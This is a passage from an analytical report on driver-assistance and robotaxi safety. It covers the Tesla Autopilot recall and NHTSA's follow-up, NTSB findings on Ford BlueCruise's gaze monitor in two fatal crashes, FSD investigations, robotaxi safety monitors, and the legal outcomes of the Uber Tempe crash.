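NHTSA later wrote that its own analysis aligned with Tesla's conclusion, but its finding went further. Tesla conceded only that its controls might not prevent misuse, while NHTSA had found that Autopilot monitored the driver too weakly for how much of the driving it took over. Larger alerts could solve the problem if the existing ones were merely too easy to overlook. To correct the mismatch NHTSA described, Tesla would need a better way of telling whether the driver was watching the road, or would have to limit what Autopilot did.

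### What the new software changed

Tesla said it would start sending out the update, version 2023.44.30, on or shortly after December 12, 2023. The filing describes these changes, among others:

- Alerts: The visual alerts on the screen become more prominent.
- Switching on and off: Drivers can engage and disengage Autosteer more simply.
- Engagement checks: The car makes additional checks when the driver switches Autosteer on, when it is in use outside controlled-access highways, and when the car approaches traffic controls.
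- Suspension: A driver who repeatedly fails to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility" eventually loses the use of Autosteer.

The filing does not specify how soon an alert appears, how many failures lead to a suspension or how long the suspension lasts. The changes depended on each car's hardware, and the oldest cars in the recall dated from 2012.

Some of the changes addressed faults that NHTSA had identified. A simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off could reduce the confusion behind the override crashes, in which drivers turned off Autosteer without noticing. But NHTSA had also criticized Autopilot for being so easy to engage. Since 2017, the NTSB had asked for software that prevents use on unsuitable roads, and the extra checks outside controlled-access highways fell short of that.

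Suspension gives drivers a reason to pay attention, but it comes only after repeated failures. It would not have helped the drivers who crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements, because their cars had recorded no failures. The filing does not mention a camera or say whether Tesla changed those requirements.

By January 2026, Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A recall that required a workshop visit would be unlikely to reach so many. But the figure doesn't measure whether drivers paid more attention after the update.

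### Why NHTSA questioned the remedy

NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 on April 25, 2024. The agency had identified 20 crashes since the update that belonged to the same three groups, and it listed no injuries or deaths in them.

Twenty crashes show that the update had not eliminated the problem, but not whether it had reduced it. Between August 2022 and August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the same three groups, or about 18 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall is between four and five a month. The two counts are not comparable, because Tesla sent out the update in stages, so many cars did not have it for the whole period, and NHTSA may not yet have received or reviewed all the crash reports. NHTSA also gave no mileage for either period.

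NHTSA had also run preliminary tests of updated cars, and the results added to its concerns. The notice that opened the query does not describe the tests.

Tesla had also told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse that part. This is odd in a safety recall, particularly one about misuse, because drivers who trust Autopilot too much are probably the least likely to choose closer supervision. However, NHTSA did not identify the optional part. The choice would matter much less if that part was only a simpler way to switch on Autosteer than if it affected the monitoring.

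Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that appeared to address the same concerns. NHTSA wanted to know why the company had not included them in the remedy. Including them would have required Tesla to acknowledge that the updates fixed a safety defect and to report publicly how many cars had received them.

NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome by December 2026. If so, the query had been open for about 32 months by then, four times the agency's target for such cases. Until NHTSA reaches a conclusion, the recall is better evidence that Autopilot's earlier safeguards were inadequate than that the current ones are adequate.

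### How a camera judges attention

A camera aimed at the driver's face can measure signs of attention that a steering-wheel sensor cannot. Head position shows roughly where the driver is facing. The eyes give a more precise direction, which matters because a driver can look down at a phone while hardly moving their head. The eyelids can show whether the driver is falling asleep.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in detail one such monitor, in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain limited-access highways that Ford had mapped, as long as they watched the road.

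A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes and head. The software then assigned the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument panel, the center screen or the footwell. Only the windshield counted as attentive. If the driver looked elsewhere, the following happened:

1. After 5 seconds, the car displayed a warning and sounded a chime. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, where the warning appeared, the chime came 3 seconds later.
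2. If the driver still did not look at the road, the alerts became more urgent, with a continuous sound and a warning the driver could feel.
3. If there was still no response, the car braked to about 6 mph or to a stop.

This is much faster than Autopilot's early steering-wheel check, which could let several minutes pass before the first message. But at 70 mph, a car travels more than 500 feet in 5 seconds.

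The timer also had a serious weakness, because a 0.2-second look at the road was normally enough to restart it. A driver could in principle look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, looking away 96 percent of the time without receiving an alert.

Ford's camera did not check for drowsiness or impairment. A separate feature inferred drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it was unavailable when BlueCruise steered the car and the driver had less to do.

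Even an accurate eye tracker measures only where someone is looking. A driver may look at the road while thinking about something else. The NTSB calls this disengagement unintentional and attributes it largely to a task that demands too little attention. Texting or watching a video is intentional disengagement, which is easier for a camera to detect.

### Where drivers look when the automation is on

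On-road studies suggest that Level 2 systems change what drivers look at. In its review of this research, the NTSB cites Reagan and colleagues (2021, 2025), who found that drivers were more likely to handle phones or the car's screens with the automation on. Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021) found that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road both became longer.

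Drivers choose when to use the automation, which weakens these comparisons. They may switch it on mainly on quiet, straight roads, where they would look at a phone more often even in an ordinary car. Unless a study compares similar roads and traffic, some of the apparent effect of the automation may come from the easier driving. The findings still fit the laboratory work on complacency that the board cited after the Tempe crash. In that work, the experimenters rather than the volunteers decided when the automation was on.

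The research also supports monitoring the pattern of a driver's glances instead of timing each one separately. A driver can keep every glance away from the road short and still see very little of it. This apparently happened in the first of the two BlueCruise crashes, in San Antonio, Texas.

### San Antonio: a distracted driver whom the car judged attentive

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode was traveling at about 75 mph in the center lane of Interstate 10, where the limit was 70 mph. It hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the lane, killing the Honda's driver. His blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped there.

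The driver ahead of the Ford had narrowly avoided the Honda by changing lanes. The Ford's driver did not brake or steer. He told police he had been following directions to a charging station and had seen only "a black thing". According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said he was definitely paying attention to the road.

The car's monitoring module had recorded his gaze five times a second. The NTSB used its data to reconstruct the last five seconds:

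| Seconds before impact | Where he was looking | Duration (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Center screen | 1.4 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Center screen | 1.6 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Center screen | 1.0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 |

He looked at the road for one second out of five. Each look was long enough to restart the timer, but the board concluded that it was too short for him to recognize the Honda as a hazard. The monitor classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. None of his looks at the screen exceeded two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for in-car devices.

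The monitor had alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for 5 or 8 seconds. He must have looked back at the road after each alert, but within seconds of the second one he was looking at the screen again, so the alerts did not get him to supervise the car.

The NTSB calculated that he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This seems slightly wrong, because most of the look away that triggered the first alert happened more than 30 seconds before the crash. The total fits the last 34 to 37 seconds better. It is also a minimum, since the records do not show every short look away between the alerts. Either way, he spent much of the final half minute not watching the road.

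The gaze data make this a firmer finding than those in the earlier Autopilot reports, in which the board had to infer inattention.

### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a stationary Toyota. The Hyundai's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of the Toyota, which had broken down. Both men died. The Mach-E was traveling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

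The monitor recorded the Ford's driver as looking toward the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But an image from the car's camera two seconds before impact showed a dark object with a straight lower edge in her left hand, near the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators tested whether a driver could use a phone there without the monitor noticing. They put another driver in a Mach-E, matched his position to the picture and had him look at a phone, held upright and then sideways, and at markers on the windshield and the top of the dashboard. The monitor correctly classified looks just below the windshield as off the road, but when he looked at the phone, it consistently classified his gaze as on the windshield.

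The camera sat on the steering column and pointed at the driver's face, so it could not capture an object, such as a phone, between the top of the wheel and the windshield. It could measure the direction of the driver's eyes, but not whether they were focused on the phone or on the road beyond it.

The test used only one driver and one car, but that is enough to show that the gap existed. The test does not prove that the woman was reading her phone, and the NTSB described phone use only as likely. She was also impaired by alcohol, which cannabis may have made worse, so she might have looked at the road without responding. Newsday reported in March 2026 that she faced a charge of DUI homicide, with no trial date set.

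### Why the automation did not brake

Ford relied largely on the driver to respond to stationary vehicles. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control did not slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this design because the system might mistake a road sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking for it could surprise the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the limitation. Uber had added its one-second pause in braking out of concern about the same kind of false alarm.

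Automatic emergency braking was still on in both cars, but it would brake only when the combined radar and camera data gave the highest level of confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to react in conditions like these, at high speed and at night. In Philadelphia, the system detected the stationary Hyundai from the combined data only 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away, with a confidence of 0 out of 5.

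BlueCruise was therefore least able to deal with a stopped car at the speeds for which Ford offered hands-free driving, up to 80 mph. Better monitoring would make the driver more likely to notice the car, but Ford could also have made the system depend less on the driver. Drivers could use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking turned off, and the speed assistance feature let them set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. Ford's map listed the limit in the Philadelphia work zone as 55 mph, so the car could have allowed 75 mph even with that feature on, unless its camera had read the 45 mph signs.

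### Would stricter monitoring have been enough?

Euro NCAP already had stricter requirements for its top safety ratings. The NTSB compared them with Ford's monitor:

| | Ford's monitor | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds, or 8 with a chime if looking at the instrument panel | Detect after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detect when they add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
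| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detect |

In San Antonio, the three-second limit would have triggered both earlier alerts at least two seconds sooner. But the stricter rules might not have warned the driver during his last three looks at the screen, because each lasted less than three seconds and together they lasted four. If he had watched the road for two seconds after the previous alert, the ten-second count would have restarted.

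Detecting a phone would have been more useful in Philadelphia if the driver was using one, but it would not have addressed her impairment. The board repeated an earlier recommendation that NHTSA require new cars to detect alcohol-impaired drivers and limit their driving.

Despite the two crashes, cameras may still be better than steering-wheel sensors at monitoring drivers. The board considered Ford's camera-based system an improvement on measuring wheel torque alone. The board's evidence also leaves out any cases where an alert made a driver look up in time.

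Federal crash counts cannot settle the comparison either. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents to NHTSA, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford reported 35. But Ford's wireless data did not include airbag deployments, so the company often could not learn of a crash automatically. It found out about the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks later and about the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month later.

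### The board's conclusions

In findings adopted on March 31, 2026, the NTSB concluded that Ford's monitor "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction" because brief looks at the road could restart the timer. But it did not include the monitor in either statement of probable cause.

The board attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, which it said resulted from overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the system's failure to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor, along with the Honda's position on the highway. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment, likely phone use and overreliance on the system, followed by her speed and Ford's failure to control it properly. In the Mountain View crash, by contrast, the board had listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor. The evidence against Ford's monitor in San Antonio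 was at least as direct, since the car had measured the driver's distraction and still rated him attentive.

The board recommended that NHTSA require all new Level 2 cars to have driver monitors that can add up short looks away, distinguish the road from an object in front of it, and repeat alerts often enough to keep those looks short. It asked Ford to make similar changes to its new vehicles. This replaced the board's 2020 recommendations on driver monitoring. NHTSA had told the board in July 2025 that SAE International had shown little interest in helping to develop standards, but that the agency had the expertise to develop them itself.

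The European Union has required distraction warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. NHTSA presented early results from its own research in November 2025 but had made no progress toward a rule by the time of the board's report. WardsAuto noted that NHTSA's defect office opened a separate investigation of BlueCruise.

### Tesla's cabin camera and sleeping drivers

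Tesla now combines its steering-wheel sensors with a cabin camera that tracks eye and head movements, according to *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The NTSB's tests apply only to Ford's system, so they do not show whether Tesla's camera has the same gaps. But there is evidence that some Tesla drivers can still stop supervising altogether.

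In September 2026, NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reported that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos in a letter to the Secretary of Transportation. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when the camera was obstructed or when drivers wore sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. NBC also found 13 citations in California for dangerous use of the systems, according to Darth Sahara.

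Videos cannot show how common sleeping at the wheel is, because passersby film only a few of the drivers they see and some people may have pretended to sleep. By January 2026 nearly all the recalled cars had the new software, so the 17 recent videos are still relevant to the recall. But they do not establish that the remedy failed, since some of the cars may have been newer than those recalled or may have been using FSD instead of Autopilot.

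Tesla still says that both systems need a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, but CNA reported that many drivers say they can take their hands off for long periods. If the drivers are right, the steering-wheel check now matters less and monitoring depends more on the camera.

Zing News' *Chính phủ Mỹ lo ngại khi người lái Tesla 'ngủ gật'* reported that Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message on Tesla's screen, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", arguing that it was dangerous to encourage tired drivers to switch on FSD. A possible justification for the message is that FSD might keep the car in its lane if the driver nodded off, while an ordinary car would drift out of it. But someone must be awake to correct FSD's mistakes, which is a good reason for the message to tell a drowsy driver to stop and rest instead.

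## Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and robotaxis with safety monitors, 2024 to 2026

In most of the Autopilot crashes, the car kept going and the driver had to notice that it was not going to brake. FSD also turns at intersections, changes lanes and moves off from traffic lights, so its driver must also be ready for the car to make a wrong move without warning. Autopilot sometimes made such moves too, as when it steered toward the barrier at Mountain View, but FSD has more chances to make them because it makes many more decisions on a city street than Autopilot does on a highway.

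NHTSA is investigating FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust, and reports that FSD ran red lights and drove on the wrong side of the road. Meanwhile, Tesla has used the same technology to carry passengers in Austin, Texas, at first with an employee in the car and then, from January 2026, sometimes without one.

### How long a driver has to catch the error

Suppose a car is approaching a red light at 45 mph and normally brakes gently, at 0.3 g. It has to start braking about 225 feet from the stop line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 0.8 g, needs about 185 feet to stop. The car covers the 40 feet between those two points in 0.6 seconds, so the driver has only that long to conclude that the car is not going to stop.

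If the car stops and then moves off while the light is still red, an attentive driver has a better chance of stopping it in time. Accelerating at a gentle 0.2 g, the car would travel about 7 feet while the driver reacted and 2 more while braking. But many drivers look away while waiting at a light.

Drivers have the least time to correct FSD when it drifts into oncoming traffic. Two cars approaching each other at 40 mph each close the gap at 117 feet per second. If they are 200 feet apart when FSD crosses the center line, they will meet in 1.7 seconds, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has about 0.2 seconds to steer back.

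Keeping hands on the wheel helps more against this kind of error than it did in the frontal Autopilot crashes. It had let the Mountain View driver correct Autopilot's steering on earlier mornings. A cabin camera can confirm that a driver is watching the road, but a driver with their hands in their lap takes longer to correct the steering.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened PE24031, which covered about 2.4 million cars, on October 17, 2024, after four crash reports. When it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury. The person who died was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Just Auto reported that the agency was also examining whether six more crashes were related.

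FSD detects the road with cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognize when the cameras cannot see well enough and to warn the driver. For the warning to prevent a crash, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Glare, fog or dust begins to obscure the cameras' view.
2. The software recognizes the problem.
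3. It alerts the driver.
4. The driver looks up if necessary, understands the alert and takes over.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 65 mph, a car is 95 feet from impact when a warning comes one second before the crash. A driver who takes a second and a half to react would hit the vehicle ahead before touching the brake.

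A driver who can see the road reasonably well through low sun has no way of telling that the camera cannot, and so may not know that help is needed. In thick fog the driver may see no better than the camera, and would then be a weaker backup than in the Autopilot crashes at brightly lit emergency scenes. NHTSA's closing document for PE24031 does not report how long each hazard was visible, so it is unclear how many of the nine crashes a fully attentive driver could have avoided.

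Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023, to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update, if installed in the cars, might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, and expected no effect on the other six.

In April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon counting", which it claimed eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released this or which cars had it. Better processing of glare would not necessarily help with fog or dust, which hide the object.

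Radar might have helped, because fog and dust affect it little. Jalopnik quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that cameras had become so good that adding radar made the combined signal worse. Radar did not prevent the crashes at Williston and Culver City, but those cars failed in clear air, which is a different problem from cameras obscured by glare or fog.

The engineering analysis, EA26002, covers 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) said it would assess whether FSD can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond.

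### What Tesla tells the driver

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated July 2, 2026, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla for the time between each stage of detection, alert and disengagement, and for the confidence threshold that triggers an alert. A low threshold produces false alarms, which drivers learn to ignore, but raising it delays warnings. NHTSA also asked how Tesla had reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether this had made the software miss more real hazards. Uber faced a similar choice when it suppressed braking to avoid false alarms.

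In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to make a frequent message less annoying, and NHTSA has asked for its reasons and any safety tests. Without a chime, the alert can't warn a driver who is looking elsewhere, and that driver may need it most.

NHTSA also listed 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate and whether it implied more capability than FSD has. Tesla had written that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk had written that it "can operate in all conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while using one version, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Another post included a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the steering wheel.

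These statements are hard to reconcile with Tesla's position that FSD needs an attentive driver at all times. Tesla does state this requirement, for example in a footnote to the web page where it says FSD "Drives for You". Under the principle of foreseeable misuse, a footnote may not be enough if the company's chief executive encourages the misuse. But NHTSA has not shown that any of the nine drivers saw the posts. It asked Tesla for any research it has on what owners believe FSD can do in poor visibility, and for a list of everything Tesla considers acceptable for a driver to do while using FSD.

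Tesla gave investigators a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras and requested the communications and test records behind it. The document's contents are not public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the case were either fully redacted or requests by Tesla for redaction.

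Tesla's reply was due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case by December 2026. The agency aims to finish an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case means by September 2027.

### Red lights and wrong-way driving

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012, which covers about 2.9 million cars, on October 7, 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. The agency sorted the reports by alleged violation, and the categories overlap because some reports allege more than one.

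| Alleged behavior | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran or misread a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered an opposing lane or turned the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In all six crashes, the Tesla entered the intersection on a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped at the light before driving through it. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the error was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action to address the problem there, but this does not show that the software handles similar intersections correctly.

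Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do as it approached a red light or before it entered the wrong lane. NHTSA found that in some of the reported incidents FSD appeared to change into an opposing lane with "little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene". The investigation therefore focuses on whether unexpected actions by FSD "forestall the driver's supervision". If they do, telling drivers to pay attention is not an adequate safeguard, because even an attentive driver would react too late.

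NHTSA has not yet shown this. The complaints are allegations, and only three of the 44 in the October count involved a crash. In most of the others, the driver may have corrected the car in time, or there may have been nothing in the way. Tesla's reports cover only crashes, because the federal order does not require companies to report errors that drivers caught. Neither source can therefore show what share of these errors drivers catch.

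In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) required Tesla to provide a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to show what FSD planned to do, what it displayed to the driver, whether it classified the driver as attentive, and when the driver steered or braked. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The agency added violations at railroad crossings to the alleged defect.

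By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44 in October, along with 14 crash reports and four media reports. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, makes the increase look small by comparing the 62 complaints with October's total of 58 incidents, which included other kinds of report. Ott also reports Tesla's defense that it has repeatedly told drivers the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene.

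Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of them, including the data on miles driven with FSD, to February 23. The case appears to have remained a preliminary evaluation in December 2026, 14 months after it opened, compared with the agency's target of eight months.

### What the crash reports leave out

A report that FSD was on does not establish that it caused the crash. On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 in Katy, Texas, went straight through an intersection where the road ended and hit a house, killing a person inside. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had engaged FSD. But the car's data indicated that he then overrode it by pressing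 the accelerator all the way down, and the car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

According to the headline on Condon's article, a human was steering. The board's July report mentions only the accelerator and does not explain why the driver pressed it. The board had not determined a probable cause when it published the report.

Other crashes may be missing from the count. During the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit query, which checks legal compliance, into Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Redactions also make the submitted reports less useful, including those on the three fatal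 crashes that Hill and Parkinson described in November 2026.

### Tesla's claim that FSD is safer

According to Tesla's published figures, American drivers using FSD can expect to travel millions of miles before a major crash. BGR's *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* (2026) notes that Forbes considered Tesla's method somewhat skewed. Such comparisons have the same problems for FSD as they did for Autopilot, including differences in roads and in what counts as a crash.

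FSD's figures also measure the software and the driver together. If FSD starts to run a red light and the driver stops it, the trip still counts as miles without a crash. A good record could come from good software, vigilant drivers or both. It cannot show how FSD would perform without supervision, which passengers in a robotaxi without a monitor would need to know.

NHTSA also questioned the claim that Tesla's cars worldwide cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare". That would be about 200 million miles a day for all Teslas, not only those using FSD. More driving gives Tesla more rare events to learn from, but it does not show how often the software handles them correctly.

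Independent counts are no better as a measure of safety. BGR cites a website, Tesla Deaths, that had attributed 65 fatal crashes to cars with Autopilot or FSD on by November 2025, but gives no mileage from which to calculate a crash rate. In both investigations, NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD on and off, which would allow a fairer comparison if the agency published it.

### Safety monitors in the robotaxis

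Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025. An employee serving as safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat with a finger on a kill switch, according to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*. When the service expanded onto highways, Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat. InsideEVs (2026) reported that Tesla's ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area had safety drivers behind the wheel.

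Uber's operators in Tempe could steer and brake from the driver's seat. A Tesla monitor in the passenger seat could stop the car but had no ordinary way to steer it. Stopping is the right response to a hazard such as Elaine Herzberg crossing the road, and an attentive monitor might have been able to help if the stop switch made the car brake quickly and hard. Stopping is much less useful when the car has entered an opposing lane, because it leaves the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

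Both jobs required a person to watch software that usually worked, so the same complacency could develop. A passenger in a robotaxi might discourage a monitor from looking at a phone, somewhat as the second operator did at Uber. But passengers were also exposed to the risk, whereas Vasquez was alone in her vehicle. No public account describes how Tesla trained its monitors or checked their attention, so its practices can't be compared with the NTSB's findings about Uber.

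The crash reports allow a rough estimate of how safe the robotaxis were with monitors. DSHR's Blog (2026) reproduces a calculation that the Austin robotaxis had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, nearly all with a monitor in the car. It concludes that they crashed almost four times as often as a normal driver, based on Tesla's own figures for normal drivers.

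With so few crashes, chance could put the true rate anywhere from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even at the lower rate, the robotaxis would crash about twice as often as the human benchmark. The comparison may also be unfair, which is a bigger concern than chance. Companies must report fairly minor crashes of vehicles with an ADS, and the mileage is extrapolated from the paid miles Tesla had announced through November, so it may leave out trips without passengers. Tesla also withholds its descriptions of the crashes, while its competitors Waymo and Zoox publish theirs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of Tesla's crashes were another driver's fault, or whether the monitor tried to intervene.

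The estimate is a reason for concern about the service, but not a reliable measure of its safety. Like the FSD figures, it leaves out crashes that the human supervisors prevented. To learn how the cars would perform without supervisors, Tesla would need to know how often the supervisors stopped the car and what would have happened if they had not.

Tesla's earlier trial with employees was too small to reveal a crash rate of one per 57,000 miles. Tesla said in April 2025, in a post that Land Line reproduces, that the trial had covered 1,500 trips and 15,000 miles. At that crash rate, 15,000 miles of driving would most likely have produced no crashes.

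### When the monitors left

On January 22, 2026, Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin with no employee in the car. Only "a few" cars ran this way at first, mixed in with the monitored fleet, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the proportion of cars without monitors would rise. Starting with a few cars exposes fewer people if the software is not ready, but it also takes a long time to gather enough miles to find out whether it is.

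Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026) states that no car in the Austin fleet had a monitor by June 22, 2026. This is weak evidence because the source is a vendor's blog that relied on a social media post. In January, Transport Topics (2026) reported that Tesla had not yet applied for the permit it would need to test without safety drivers in California.

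A Model Y operating with an empty driver's seat still has a steering wheel and pedals, so Tesla could put a safety driver back if the software proved unreliable. But Tesla built the Cybercab without permanently attached manual controls. It has no steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that it planned to expand gradually to more cars and places. A person on board cannot take over, so these cars lack the human safeguard that failed in Tempe and in the Autopilot crashes.

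NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ26002, the same day. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met all applicable federal safety standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind that certification and how much Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. The query covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

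Many of those standards assume that someone is sitting at the controls. NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings to revise them, on subjects such as brake pedals, wipers and mirrors, but the existing rules apply until it finishes (Abraham, 2026, *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*). An audit query is not a finding that Tesla broke the rules, and it does not test how well the software drives.

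In a separate petition on September 23, someone asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence was three videos, and NHTSA listed no crashes or injuries when it took up the petition in October. A safety driver could have slowed a speeding Model Y, but only the software can slow a Cybercab.

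## Who was held legally responsible

Prosecutors and civil juries, not NTSB or NHTSA, decide who is legally responsible for a death. Prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe in 2018, and again after a fatal Autopilot crash in California in 2019. Tesla won its first civil trials over Autopilot, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found it partly responsible for a death and awarded $243 million against it.

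### The decision not to charge Uber

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported, so their claims against the company never went to trial.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the criminal case to Yavapai County because they had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). On March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation".

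Polk gave no reasons in her letter for clearing Uber, and Jones Day notes that her office did not explain the decision further. She thought the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" that night. Clearing Uber removed Maricopa County's conflict of interest, so she returned the case there for further review.

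Polk made her decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings that Uber rarely watched its videos and had no safety department. Police may have given her office some of those facts, but her office could not have read the board's analysis of them.

Uber would have been hard to prosecute. Arizona had no rule on how a developer staffed its tests or checked its operators, so prosecutors would have needed to use a general offense such as negligent homicide and show that management decisions were criminally negligent and caused the death. The evidence against the operator was much more direct, because a camera had filmed her looking down. These difficulties may explain the decision not to charge Uber, but Polk does not mention them in her letter.

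### Vasquez pleads guilty to endangerment

A Maricopa County grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty. The charge was negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to ABC15. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead. Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Under the agreement, the offense would become a misdemeanor if she met the conditions of her probation.

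The two offenses require different states of mind. In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death by failing to perceive a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, which requires knowing of the risk and disregarding it. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, she did not have to admit that she caused Herzberg's death, but the offense does involve knowingly taking a risk.

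The plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking at the wheel, because a defendant facing prison has a strong reason to accept probation. The plea also meant that no jury considered how much Uber's management had contributed to the crash.

### A Tesla driver in Los Angeles

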